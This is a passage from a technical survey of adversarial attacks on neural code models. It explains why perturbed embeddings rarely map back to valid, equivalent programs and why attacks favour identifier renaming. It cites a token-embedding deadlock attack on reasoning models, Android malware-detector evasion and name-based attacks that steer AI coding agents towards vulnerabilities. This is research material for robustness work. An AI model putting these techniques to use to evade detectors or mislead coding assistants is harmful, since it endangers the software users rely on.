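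To find the cause, Capozzi and colleagues ran GCAM again without requiring the result to correspond to real instructions. Its success rate was then 86.03% to 99.81% for targeted attacks and 97.01% to 100% for untargeted ones. The gradients were therefore good enough, and most of the loss must come from converting the result back to real code. For Gemini and GMN, the relaxed attack could also use negative counts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. For SAFE, rounding was the only requirement they dropped. Even if SAFE had the lowest rate in each range, rounding lowered its success rate by at least 58 percentage points in the targeted attack and about 9 in the untargeted one. The effect was probably larger in the targeted attack because many real instructions move a function away from its original, but few move it towards a particular target.

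### A vector with no usable token nearby

More recent measurements come from language models working on text. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a single vector, placed in front of a maths problem, to make the model write "Wait" or "But" after each reasoning step and so never finish. On 50 problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without the vector. When they replaced the vector with the nearest real token, the attack's loss returned to about its level before optimisation.

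They then tested how far the vector could move before the attack failed. They optimised two vectors from different random starts and measured the loss along the line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector still worked after a small shift. When they rounded the points on the line to the nearest tokens, the loss was high everywhere, including at the ends, so those tokens lay outside the region where the attack worked.

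Zhang and colleagues tried to enlarge this region by adding random noise to the vector during optimisation. The optimisation converged with noise of standard deviation 0.2, about ten times the spread of the model's own embedding values, but the rounded token still failed. This may be because random noise in thousands of dimensions rarely points along the few directions the attack depends on, whereas rounding may remove exactly the components along those directions.

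Rounding during the optimisation didn't help either. Every 300 steps they moved the vector to the nearest token and continued from there, but the loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not shrink. Other measures of distance, including cosine similarity, also failed. They finally replaced the row for the token "!!!!!" in the model's embedding matrix with the optimised vector. To do this, an attacker must be able to alter the model before the victim uses it.

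This vector had to work on every problem. A renaming attack has the easier task of changing one answer about one program, so rounding might weaken it less. The experiment still rules out the explanation that rounding fails only because the optimised vector is too fragile.

### Long embeddings and an attack without gradients

The gradient score tends to favour names with long embeddings, while the last term of the rounding rule favours short ones. Cosine similarity ignores length, and in the four-name example it would start selecting `data` at a step size of 1 instead of 1.28.

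In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly found that rare and extremely common tokens have short embeddings, and they link this to how much information a token carries. About 90% of the embeddings in their model had barely moved from their random starting values, so an attack that rounds to a rare token may have little effect. The most common tokens occur in so many contexts that they carry little information.

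Springer and colleagues attacked code2seq, a successor to code2vec that splits a name into words and adds up the embeddings of the first five. Their attack picks a local variable at random and renames it to a word with one of the longest embeddings, repeated five times. The sum is then five times as long as the word's embedding. An attacker without the model's weights can pick frequent words instead. The attack computes no gradients and doesn't need to run the model on candidate names.

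The table gives code2seq's F1 score for predicting method names. A lower score means a stronger attack. Each new name is one word repeated five times.

| Training data | No attack | Random word | Long embedding | Frequent word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, small | 36.9 | 31.0 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| Java, medium | 56.4 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| Java, large | 60.8 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Python | 31.3 | 20.9 | 15.3 | 17.2 |

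Choosing words by frequency works almost as well as choosing them by embedding length, and on the medium Java data it works better. Repetition is essential. On the large Java data, a single word with a long embedding lowered the score only to 54.2, while a single random word lowered it slightly further, to 53.6. These figures may slightly overstate the attack's effect, because Springer and colleagues chose how many words to count as "long" or "frequent" based on which number gave the lowest score on the test programs.

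*STRATA* also compares its attack with a gradient-based renaming attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, using code2seq models trained on the small Java data. The gradient-based attack left 93.9% of the original F1 score, while *STRATA*'s attack left 74.4% with long embeddings and 77.2% with frequent words. A stronger version of the gradient-based attack, which could also insert statements, left 59.4%. On the same machine, the gradient-based attack took several hours, while *STRATA*'s altered 20,000 programs within seconds.

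In a targeted version, the attacker tries to make a particular word appear in the predicted method name by using that word, repeated five times, as the variable's name. On the large Java data, this worked in 37.1% of attempts when the target word had a long embedding, and in 3.9% when the target could be any word.

The length of an embedding predicts its effect in some models but not others. Springer and colleagues found the same link between frequency and length in a BiLSTM, a network that reads a program as a sequence of tokens, but words with long embeddings did no more damage than random words. They suspect code2seq is more vulnerable because it adds the embeddings together.

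### Names made of several pieces

Models such as CodeBERT keep a separate embedding for each piece of a name instead of adding them together, so an attacker has to round each one to its own token. Each rounding moves the input further from the vectors the attacker optimised, and the resulting tokens must also form a usable name. For example, the pieces `in` and `t` join to form `int`, a keyword that can't be used as a name. The tokenizer may also split the joined name differently from the way the attacker assembled it, so the model receives different embeddings from the ones the attacker chose.

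The token nearest to a perturbed embedding may not be valid in an identifier. In OASIS, the code-search model that Wang and colleagues attacked, only 74,194 of the 151,665 tokens are. If the nearest token is not one of them, the attacker has to round the embedding to a valid token farther away.

OASIS also has several tokens for the same name, because its tokenizer sometimes attaches the preceding character. The variable `query` can appear as one token that includes an opening bracket and elsewhere as another that includes a space. These tokens have separate embeddings, so an attacker who rounded them independently could rename the variable `number` in one place and `count` in the other. Two different variables could also round to the same name.

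Wang and colleagues choose tokens by gradient score rather than by rounding, but they face the same problem. They consider only replacements that exist in every required form, such as `number` with a bracket and `number` with a space. They then use an assignment algorithm to choose all the replacements at once, finding the highest total score without using any replacement twice. An attack based on rounding could use the same algorithm with distances in place of scores.

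An attack can also represent each whole name as a single vector. In *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) use a separately trained encoder to turn variable names into vectors and search these for substitutes. Every candidate is then a complete name, although its position in the encoder's space may be a poor predictor of its effect on the model under attack.

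An attacker can also train a network to do the rounding. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a network that learns to recover a text document's tokens from the vectors that a search model computes for them, which contain information about the neighbouring words. The attacker perturbs these vectors and has the network produce a new document. Applied to code, this method would always produce tokens, but the training objective would not make the network use one name for all occurrences of a variable or write a program that parses.

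## Why few perturbed representations correspond to valid, equivalent programs

Suppose an attacker has perturbed a program's embeddings and rounded each one to a real token. The result is text again, but it may not parse. Even if it parses, it may use undeclared names, confuse types or compute something else. This Java method returns the larger of two integers:

```java
int max(int a, int b) {
    int best = a;
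    if (b > best) best = b;
    return best;
}
```

Each row of the table changes one token in the line that starts with `if`.

| Requirement | Line after rounding | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | `if (b > best ( best = b;` | The brackets don't balance |
| Declaration and scope | `if (b > best) rest = b;` | There is no variable called `rest` |
| Types | `if (b + best) best = b;` | The condition must be true or false, but a sum is a number |
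| Behaviour | `if (b < best) best = b;` | The method compiles but returns the smaller integer |

Some replacements are harmless, such as changing `>` to `>=`, because the two differ only when `b` equals `best`, and the assignment then has no effect. Replacing `best` with `a` in the condition is also safe, because `best` still equals `a` at that point. The same replacement in the last line would make the method always return `a`, so whether a token is acceptable depends on the rest of the program.

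Each further requirement can force the attacker to move further from the perturbed vector. Suppose the vector in the operator's position has these squared distances to four tokens:

| Token | Squared distance | Parses | Compiles | Returns the larger integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | 0.2 | no | no | no |
| `+` | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| `<` | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| `>=` | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes |

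Plain rounding gives `;`. Java has 19 symbols for binary operators, excluding assignment operators, and any of them would make the line grammatical again. The compiler would accept six of them here, and only `>` and `>=` preserve the method's behaviour.

### The nearest grammatical program

A context-free grammar defines syntax by rules, for example that an if statement consists of `if`, an opening bracket, an expression, a closing bracket and a statement. Any expression is allowed between the brackets, whatever the rest of the program contains. Aho and Peterson (1972), in *A Minimum Distance Error-Correcting Parser for Context-Free Languages*, gave an algorithm that finds the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to make a string grammatical. According to Saha (2014), in *The Dyck Language Edit Distance Problem in Near-linear Time*, its running time is proportional to |G|²n³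 for a string of n tokens and a grammar of size |G|, and a later algorithm reduced this to |G|n³. *An error correcting parser for context free grammars* (2014) gives a faster method for strings that need few edits. If M edits are enough, its running time is proportional to M times the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices, and that multiplication takes less than cubic time.

These algorithms count edits, whereas an attacker wants the grammatical program whose embeddings are closest to the perturbed vectors. The same approach works if the model has one vector for each of the lexer's tokens. Any context-free grammar can take a form in which each rule produces either two smaller phrases or a single token. Let D(A, i, k) be the smallest total squared distance at which positions i to k can form a phrase of type A. Then

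D(A, i, i) = min over rules A → t of ‖e′ᵢ − e_t‖²

D(A, i, k) = min over rules A → B C and i ≤ j < k of D(B, i, j) + D(C, j+1, k)

Here e′ᵢ is the perturbed vector at position i and e_t is the embedding of token t. The value for the whole program is the distance to the nearest grammatical program of the same length, and retracing the choices gives that program. An attacker can therefore compute the exact projection that PGD requires when grammar is the only constraint. The computation takes polynomial time but is slow, since n³ is 125 million for a program of 500 tokens.

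The nearest grammatical program is often not the intended one. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (Considine, 2025) describes a tool that repairs programmers' syntax errors in Python. It finds every grammatical program within a chosen number of edits and ranks them with models trained on real code. The tool searches up to one edit beyond the minimum needed for a repair, and Considine reports that at larger distances there are typically too many repairs to list.

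The experiments cover snippets of fewer than 80 tokens that needed at most three edits, but rounding a heavily perturbed program could break dozens of tokens. The tool also erases names and literals first, leaving 88 kinds of token, so it can't detect undeclared variables.

### Names and types

A context-free grammar can match brackets because they nest. It can't check that two names of arbitrary length are spelled the same, so it can't confirm that a variable has a declaration. With a finite vocabulary, a grammar could have separate rules for every possible set of declared names, but a vocabulary of 75,000 names has 2⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰ such sets.

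A compiler can easily check declarations by keeping a table of names, but finding the nearest program that passes this check is harder. Suppose a method declares k variables of the same type and uses them in many places. The attacker must choose k different names for the declarations, then give each use whichever of these names is closest to its perturbed vector. If each name in the vocabulary is close to some of the uses and far from the rest, the attacker has to find k names so that every use is close to at least one of them. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

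Even the best solution could attach a use to the wrong variable and change what the program does. An attacker can avoid both problems by keeping each use tied to its original variable and choosing only new names. The remaining problem is to match variables to names, which Wang and colleagues solved with a standard assignment algorithm.

Context-free grammars also cannot express type rules. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) gives the example of an unfinished TypeScript expression, `parseInt(num`, in which `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires text. A filter that checks only grammar rejects the continuation `;` but accepts three others that are also invalid: `ber`, which produces the undeclared name `number`; `()`, which calls a number as if it were a function; and `, 10)`, which passes a number instead of text. Adding `.toString()` is correct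 because it converts the number to text.

Mündler and colleagues found that when language models wrote TypeScript, an average of 6% of compilation errors were syntax errors and 94% were failed type checks. Programs recovered by rounding perturbed vectors would probably have a much larger share of syntax errors, since language models have learned the grammar well. The figures still show that many grammatical programs don't compile.

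One method checks, as a model writes code, whether the unfinished program can still become a well-typed one. For expressions, it searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations, looking for a path from the current type to the required type. For example, applying `.toString` to a number leads to a function, and calling that function gives a string.

An attacker could use the same check while rounding a program from left to right, choosing at each position the nearest token that leaves a well-typed completion possible. Within the subset of TypeScript that the method covers, the result would pass the type checker. But an early choice could force the attacker to use distant tokens later, so the result might not be the nearest well-typed program. It could also contain errors that the type checker accepts, like `b < best`.

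### Behaviour

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. For example, a new line at the start of `max` could run a program Q, which takes no input and has no effect on other programs, and ignore its result. The new method is equivalent to `max` exactly if Q eventually stops. A general test for equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem generalises the result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or all lack.

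No algorithm can always find the nearest equivalent program either, because it could then be used to test whether two programs are equivalent. To compare P with Q, one would pad them to the same length with empty statements and run the algorithm to find the program equivalent to P that is nearest to Q's embeddings. It would return Q if and only if P and Q were equivalent.

These results concern programs in general. Particular cases can be easy, as with `>` and `>=` in `max`, but testing every input is rarely practical. Two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of values, so testing `max` on all of them at a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years. Testing only some pairs can miss errors. For example, if `>` becomes `!=`, the method always returns `b`, yet it passes every test in which the second integer is at least as large as the first.

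### Choosing among safe changes

Attackers can avoid testing for equivalence by using only changes that preserve behaviour by design, such as renaming a variable or inserting code that never runs. They must then choose which changes to make and in what order, and finding the sequence that raises the loss most is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

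The proof uses finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept the string if they end in certain states. Given several automata, deciding whether some string exists that all of them accept is PSPACE-complete. The proof turns this question into an attack:

1. The program has one variable for each automaton, and assigns it the number of that automaton's starting state.
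2. For each symbol, the attacker has a transformation that replaces these numbers with the states the automata would enter after reading it. Another transformation leaves the program unchanged.
3. The loss is 1 if every variable holds an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

A sequence of transformations then corresponds to a string, and the loss reaches 1 if and only if all the automata accept it. For example, suppose there is only one symbol, one automaton counts symbols modulo 2 and accepts at 1, and another counts modulo 3 and accepts at 2. The program starts with `int v1 = 0; int v2 = 0;`. After five transformations it contains `int v1 = 1; int v2 = 2;`, and the loss is 1. After one to four transformations the loss is still 0, so an attacker who keeps only changes that raise the loss would never reach a loss of 1.

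For the transformations to preserve behaviour, the rest of the program must not depend on these variables. The proof also uses a loss built for the purpose, whereas a trained network's loss might give the attacker more guidance. The sequences can also be extremely long, since m automata with n states each may need a string of up to nᵐ symbols. With eight transformations and sequences of five, an attacker could simply try all 8⁵ = 32,768 possibilities. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is efficient in every case (unless all PSPACE problems can be solved efficiently), but it doesn't show that ordinary attacks are hard.

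### The inverse feature-mapping problem

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues combine these requirements in a formal framework that covers images, documents and programs. They developed it for malware detection, where a model may represent an Android app by features such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains.

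Let φ be the function that turns a program z into its vector x = φ(z). An attack on the vector looks for a perturbation δ that makes the model give a chosen wrong label t to x + δ. If h_i(x) is the model's score for label i, the attacker tries to make

f_t(x) = max over i ≠ t of h_i(x) − h_t(x)

negative, because t then has the highest score. The inverse feature-mapping problem is to find a program whose vector is x + δ, or as close to it as possible. With images, φ may be hard to invert, but the attacker can usually differentiate it and so carry the gradient back to the pixels. With software this is typically impossible, because steps such as parsing and counting have no useful derivative.

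The attacker changes the program with a sequence of transformations T, and the result T(z) must satisfy four constraints:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker specifies which changes an automatic tool can make. For example, it may be able to add code but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics.** The new program must behave as the original did. Because equivalence is undecidable, Pierazzi and colleagues define this as passing a chosen set of tests.
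- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the program should find it realistic. This often requires human judgement.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** Any automatic clean-up that the attacker expects before the model sees the program must leave it unchanged.

A change can meet some of these constraints and fail others. If an attacker adds `if (false) { int upperhexdigits = 0; }` to `max`, the method still returns the larger integer, but a tool that removes dead code would delete the line. That tool would keep a new variable name, but a tool that replaces all names with standard ones would not. The definition of preserved semantics is also weaker than equivalence, since the `!=` version of `max` could meet it by passing a badly chosen set of tests.

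Pierazzi and colleagues call the four constraints Γ and the limits they impose on the vector Ω. For example, if the attacker can't remove code, some features can only increase. Being within Ω is necessary but not sufficient for a vector to correspond to a valid program.

### Side-effect features

To give a program a particular feature, an attacker may have to change others. Adding a function call, for instance, also requires suitable arguments and perhaps an imported library, each of which can alter the vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as a vector η. If δ* is the best perturbation within Ω, the real program's vector is

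φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

They compare η to the error left by projection because it is the difference between the point the attacker wanted and the valid point reached. In the curved-loss example from the preceding sections, the best perturbed vector for the variable `sum` is (0.5, 1), and the nearest name, `idx`, has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Rounding to `idx` gives an η of (0.3, −0.4) and reduces the rise in loss from 0.625 to 0.5.

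If the attacker starts from the best vector within Ω, side effects can only weaken the attack or leave its strength unchanged. If the attacker starts from a weaker vector, they can also strengthen it. In the same example, a step of size 0.1 gives (0.95, 0.1) and raises the loss by about 0.12. The nearest name other than `sum` is again `idx`, so mapping the vector to a new name brings the total increase to 0.5.

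An attacker who changes only a name can calculate η from the embedding table. The side effects of larger changes are generally unpredictable, and the same code can have different effects in two programs. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore measure these effects in their attack on DREBIN, a linear classifier of Android apps whose features are each present or absent. To add a feature that makes malware look harmless, they copy code containing it from a harmless app, along with everything the code needs to run. They first insert the copied code into a nearly empty app and record all the features that appear. If the total weight of these features is positive, the code would make the app look more like malware, so they discard it. For example, if the wanted feature has a weight of −0.8 but brings in two others with weights of 0.3 and 0.6, the total is 0.1 and they discard the code.

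The copied code must not run, because it could alter the malware's behaviour, and it must survive tools that delete dead code. Pierazzi and colleagues put it behind a condition based on a random logic problem that is hard for program analysis to resolve. The condition never held in 100 million trials. The difficulty of analysing programs prevents the attacker from projecting onto equivalent ones, but here it also prevents the defender from recognising the inserted code as useless. The attack was still limited by errors in the tool that modified the apps. Between 73.3% and 89.5% of transplants went through without such errors, depending on the classifier and on how confidently the attack had to fool it.

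Side effects don't always weaken an attack much. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) attacks Android malware detectors by perturbing feature vectors and mapping the results back approximately. It adds up the gradients of interdependent features, then decides whether to change them as a group. In preliminary experiments on a refined version of DREBIN's features, side effects did not notably reduce the attack's success. By contrast, rounding to real instructions greatly weakened Capozzi and colleagues' targeted attack on SAFE. One likely reason is that adding a present-or-absent feature is a well-defined edit, while a point between two instruction embeddings doesn't specify any edit.

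### When a successful vector guarantees a successful program

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a valid program can fool the model only if some vector within Ω does. This condition is necessary because the vector of any valid program that fools the model is itself within Ω and fools the model too. An attacker can therefore test vectors first and give up if none can succeed. The upper limit on the loss described for variable names in the preceding section is a special case of this condition.

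The condition holds only if Ω includes the vectors of all valid programs. Limits on perturbation size, which are standard for images, can exclude some of these vectors. In the curved-loss example, suppose the model's answer changes when the loss rises by 0.4. If the attacker can move the embedding by at most 0.2, the loss rises by at most about 0.20, and the attack on the vector fails. But renaming the variable to `idx`, whose embedding is 0.63 away, raises the loss by 0.5 and succeeds. A model that resists small perturbations of its embeddings may therefore still be vulnerable to renaming.

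A similar argument can help a defender. Li and colleagues train their detector on perturbed vectors without requiring that these correspond to real apps. If the detector withstands the worst vector in this larger set, it also withstands every real app in the set. This works only to the extent that training finds the worst vector. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that guarding against impossible apps may reduce accuracy on ordinary ones.

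Besides a successful vector within Ω, the sufficient condition requires that every permitted perturbation δ have a valid sequence of transformations T such that φ(T(z)) = x + δ. The attacker can then pick the successful perturbation and apply the matching transformations. Images roughly satisfy the second requirement because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

Code fails the second requirement, that every vector correspond to a program, because a point between two names' embeddings usually has no name. Token counts fail too, because an attacker can't add another `>` to `max` without also adding something for it to compare. An attack needs only one successful vector that corresponds to a valid program, but Pierazzi and colleagues require a program for every vector because an attacker may not know which transformations lead to a particular vector. Their proof assumes transformations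 that can each change one feature by any amount without changing the others.

As a corollary, when the second requirement holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those features and map any result back exactly. Renaming comes close to this case, because the attacker can replace a variable's one-hot vector with that of almost any other name, as long as every occurrence changes together. A mixture of one-hot vectors still corresponds to no program, so the corollary covers a search over discrete names but not a continuous relaxation of that search. It also doesn't guarantee that any of the names will fool the model.

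### Vectors without programs, and programs that share a vector

The mapping from programs to vectors may not be invertible, either because some vectors have no corresponding program or because several programs share the same vector. Pierazzi and colleagues note that both usually happen, but the importance of each varies between models.

A model with token embeddings loses little information about a program. Two programs give it different sequences of vectors unless they differ only in layout, comments, text beyond the model's length limit, or names outside the vocabulary. If a sequence comes from a real program, looking up each vector in the embedding matrix recovers that program. But a gradient step almost always produces a sequence that doesn't correspond to any program.

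Models based on counts also lose information. Swapping the two sides of the comparison in `max` gives `if (best > b) best = b;`, and the method now returns the smaller integer. Each token still occurs the same number of times, so a model that only counts tokens can't distinguish the two methods. code2vec preserves more of the structure, but it uses only a sample of a long method's path-contexts. It therefore represents two long methods identically if they differ only in paths outside the sample.

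This loss of information doesn't necessarily obstruct an attack, because the attacker needs only one suitable program and has more to choose from when many programs share a vector. Capozzi and colleagues' attack on Gemini benefits from this because the instructions it inserts never run and can be in any order. But if the counts describe code that does run, the attacker also has to work out which of the matching programs behaves like the original, and the vector doesn't contain that information.

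Converting a feature vector back into a program is also hard. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) study models that identify a program's author from features such as word frequencies and pairs of adjacent nodes in the syntax tree. They point out that a perturbed vector can require a tree the language doesn't allow. For example, every `if` in Java has exactly one condition, so no program matches a vector with one `if` and two links from an `if` to a condition.

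Quiring and colleagues observe that a single edit to a program can change many features of its vector at once, by an amount the attacker can't generally control. Moving one variable's declaration changes both word frequencies and parts of the tree. Weighting makes this worse. In `max`, `int` and `best` each make up 4 of the 29 tokens, or 13.8%. Adding the unused declaration `int x;` raises the share of `int` to 15.6% but lowers that of `best` to 12.5%, along with the share of almost every other token. So even an attacker who makes only valid edits, and thus never has to turn a vector back into a program, may have to run the model after each edit to see its effect.

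## Why attacks so often rename identifiers

Of the 45 studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed, 86.5% renamed identifiers, 64.5% inserted code that never runs, and 58% changed control flow, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Only 6% swapped library calls for equivalent ones. Renaming is popular largely because it avoids most of the difficulty of turning a perturbed vector back into a program.

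In the method `max` from the preceding section, an attacker can safely replace the operator `>` only with `>=`, but can replace the variable `best` with almost any name in the vocabulary. `max` has three variables, so a vocabulary of 75,000 names gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ versions of it, all of which return the larger integer. If the attacker considers only legal, unused names and changes every occurrence of a variable together, rounding to any of those names gives an equivalent program. Renaming therefore nearly fits Pierazzi and colleagues' corollary.

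Han and colleagues write this restriction as a mask. Let x be the program's sequence of tokens, and let m be a vector with a 1 at each identifier's position and a 0 everywhere else. The attacked program is then

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + A(m ⊙ x)

where ⊙ multiplies position by position and A changes each identifier in the same way wherever it occurs. Keywords, operators and brackets pass through unchanged. In their example, a C function has the identifiers `f`, `pv`, `size` and `v`. It still compiles after an attacker renames them to `ref`, `vpvs`, `shape` and `ve`. Arbitrary edits to its tokens instead produce text such as `CratWc voMq fDnc`, which a compiler rejects.

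### Bound variables in logic

Logicians relied on this freedom to rename variables long before there were neural models of code. The statement "for every x, x + 0 = x" means the same with y in place of x, because "for every" binds the variable and makes it a placeholder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) draws the parallel with the λ-calculus, a notation for functions in which the symbol λ binds a variable. Both λx. x + 1 and λy. y + 1 are the function that adds 1 to its argument.

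Changing a bound variable's name is known as alpha-conversion. Paulson (2024), in *Introduction to the λ-calculus*, gives the rule as

(λx. M) → (λy. M[y/x])

where M[y/x] is the expression M with y in place of every free occurrence of x, that is, every occurrence that no λ inside M binds. The new name must not already be in use as a free variable in M. The function λx. x + y adds y to its argument, and y gets its value from somewhere outside the function. Renaming x to y gives λy. y + y, which doubles its argument. The λ has captured a variable that used to be free.

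The parameters of an ordinary function are bound variables too. OpenDSA's *Complete Catalog*, an online computing textbook, gives this example in JavaScript:

```javascript
function f(t) { return 2 + t - y * t; }
```

Renaming `t` to `time` doesn't change what the function returns. If `y` is 10, `f(3)` returns −25 with either name. But renaming `t` to `y` turns the expression into `2 + y - y * y`, so `f(3)` returns −4.

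Bound variables in the lambda calculus don't need names, and the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn devised a notation without them. It replaces each bound variable with the number of λs between the variable and the λ that binds it. Two functions that differ only in the names of their bound variables then look identical. A code model that read programs in this form would be immune to such renaming, but it would also lose the information that programmers put into names.

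Consistent renaming preserves the links between a variable's occurrences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) measures this on code recovered from compiled programs by counting the pairs of occurrences that refer to the same value. It reports that consistent renaming preserved every pair. When each occurrence received its own random name, only about 28% of the pairs survived, no better than chance.

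### When renaming is safe

In a real programming language, renaming preserves behaviour under four conditions:

- The attacker changes every occurrence of the variable, and nothing else that happens to have the same spelling. A plain search-and-replace on the variable `size` would also change the call `list.size()`.
- The new name is legal, so it can't be a keyword such as `int` or start with a digit.
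- The new name doesn't capture another variable, and no other declaration captures the renamed one.
- Nothing outside the renamed code depends on the old name.

Breaking either of the first two conditions usually causes an error that a compiler reports. Captures and outside dependencies can be harder to notice.

**A name clash.** Schäfer, Ekman and de Moor (2008), in *Sound and Extensible Renaming for Java*, found that even the renaming tools in popular development environments made names refer to the wrong declaration, because the tools' safety checks were too weak. Gąsienica (2009), in slides on that paper, uses this class:

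```java
class A {
    int x;
    A(int y) { x = y; }
}
```

The constructor stores its argument in the field `x`. If an attacker renames the parameter `y` to `x`, the assignment becomes `x = x`. This compiles, but it assigns the parameter to itself and leaves the field at 0. Writing `this.x = x` would fix it. An attacker can usually avoid captures by picking a name that appears nowhere in the method. In Java this fails in rare cases, for example when a class defined inside the method inherits a field with the new name.

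**A keyword argument.** Python lets a caller refer to a function's parameters by name:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height

area(width=3, height=4)
```

If the attacker renames the parameter `width` to `w` only inside the function, a call that passes `width` as a keyword argument fails with an error. Renaming a parameter is usually safer in Java, which has no keyword arguments.

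**Lookup by string.** Even a local variable can be unsafe to rename if the program looks it up by name while running:

```python
def greet(user):
    greeting = "Hello"
    return "{greeting}, {user}".format(**locals())
```

Python's `locals()` function returns the local variables with their names. If a program uses a string to look up `greeting` in that result, renaming the variable to `tmp` without changing the string makes the program stop with an error. Java programs can look up fields and methods in a similar way through reflection, which lets a program inspect its own classes.

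**An overridden method.** In Java, a class can replace a method that it inherits by defining one with the same name:

```java
class Shape { double area() { return 0; } }
class Square extends Shape {
    double side = 2;
    double area() { return side * side; }
}
```

If a program stores a `Square` in a variable of type `Shape` and calls `area()`, the call runs the method in `Square` and returns 4. If an attacker renames that method to `extent`, both classes still compile, but the same call runs the method in `Shape` and returns 0.

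**A public field.** Code in other files can read and write a public field:

```python
class Account:
    def __init__(self):
        self.balance = 100

# in another file
account.balance = 0
```

If the attacker renames the field to `total` only in the class, the last line still runs, but it creates a new field called `balance` and leaves `total` at 100. The equivalent Java program would no longer compile.

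An attacker who has the whole program can update the other files that use a renamed identifier. This may be impossible for a library. *Modular Capture Avoidance for Program Transformations* (2015) points out that some of a method's callers may be unknown because they are in users' own code. An attacker also can't rename anything the program imports from someone else's library, since that would mean changing the library.

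These examples show why local variables are the safest targets, followed by parameters. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, rename only identifiers declared in the code snippet, and exclude cases where a name affects lookup at run time or interaction with other code. They also check that the syntax tree stays the same apart from the renamed identifiers. That check alone would not catch the clash in class `A`, because `x = y` and `x = x` have trees of the same shape.

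Other attacks carry more risk. The attack in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) renames fields as well as local variables and parameters, although each program in the data is a single method. The changed method is equivalent to the original only if someone also renames the field in the rest of the class and wherever else it is used. The model receives only the method, so its prediction is the same whether or not anyone renames the field elsewhere.

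### Other reasons to choose names

Renaming an identifier also changes the model's input in many places at once. Yefet and colleagues list this as an advantage, and note that the renamed program still compiles. They add that some variables matter so little to readability that a reader may not notice the change, though whether new names mislead people is a separate question. They also considered reordering independent statements, but an attacker would first have to analyse the program to show that the statements are independent.

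Renaming also suits gradient methods such as DAMP, which score every name at once. Swapping two statements, by contrast, changes the tokens at many positions together, and no entry in the model's input represents the swap. An attacker can still use swaps to target a label, by running the model on each reordered program and keeping any that produces that label, so Yefet and colleagues go too far when they conclude that swaps of statements or operators don't allow targeted attacks. But swaps give the attacker far fewer chances to find a change that works, because a pair of statements has only one other order, while a variable may have 100,000 other names.

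*XOXO* (2025), which describes attacks on AI coding assistants, gives the same reason for renaming identifiers rather than changing control flow. It adds that renaming lets the attacker control the size of the change precisely, by replacing one identifier at a time. Identifiers are easy to find because free parsers such as tree-sitter, which *XOXO* uses, report the position of each one.

Asgari and colleagues suggest that renaming and dead code are also popular because both let an attacker copy features from programs with a different label. An attacker can't easily give a sorting method the loop structure of a method that searches a list, but can give it the search method's variable names or add a copy of the search code that never runs.

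Renaming works as an attack only if models rely on names. Shen and colleagues found that language models generally performed worse as names became less informative and then misleading, and that the models' answers often followed the misleading names. The effect was smaller when models had to infer a variable's type and the surrounding code already determined it. The researchers also note that some reliance on names is reasonable, since names in ordinary code are usually informative.

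The choice of new name matters, as well as the loss of the old one. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that uses variable names to steer AI coding agents towards writing security vulnerabilities. Averaged over six agents, the attack succeeded 31.1% of the time with names chosen for the purpose, 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones.

### Renaming compared with other changes

Renaming was the stronger of the two attacks that Yefet and colleagues tried on code2vec, though its popularity doesn't show that it is the strongest attack in general. In their tests, 6% of predictions survived renaming, while 21.83% survived the insertion of an unused variable with a chosen name and 54.90% survived the insertion of one with a random name. In targeted attacks, insertion produced the desired label about 17% of the time on average, less than half as often as renaming.

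Yefet and colleagues think insertion is weaker because the new variable affects only a small part of the code. Renaming also removes a name that may have helped the model, whereas insertion leaves the original code intact. In a few cases, though, an attacker could reuse the same insertion without a new search. Adding the line `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict "sort" with 100% probability for several unrelated methods.

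Ramakrishnan and colleagues obtained a different ranking. They used eight kinds of change to Java methods to attack two models that predict method names, code2seq and a seq2seq model that reads the program as a sequence of subwords. Seven of the changes leave a blank for a name or a string, which the attacker fills either at random or by a gradient step like DAMP's. The table shows how far each model's F1 score dropped. Before the attack, the scores were 37.8 for seq2seq and 41.4 for code2seq.

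| Change | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap the method in try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Insert dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
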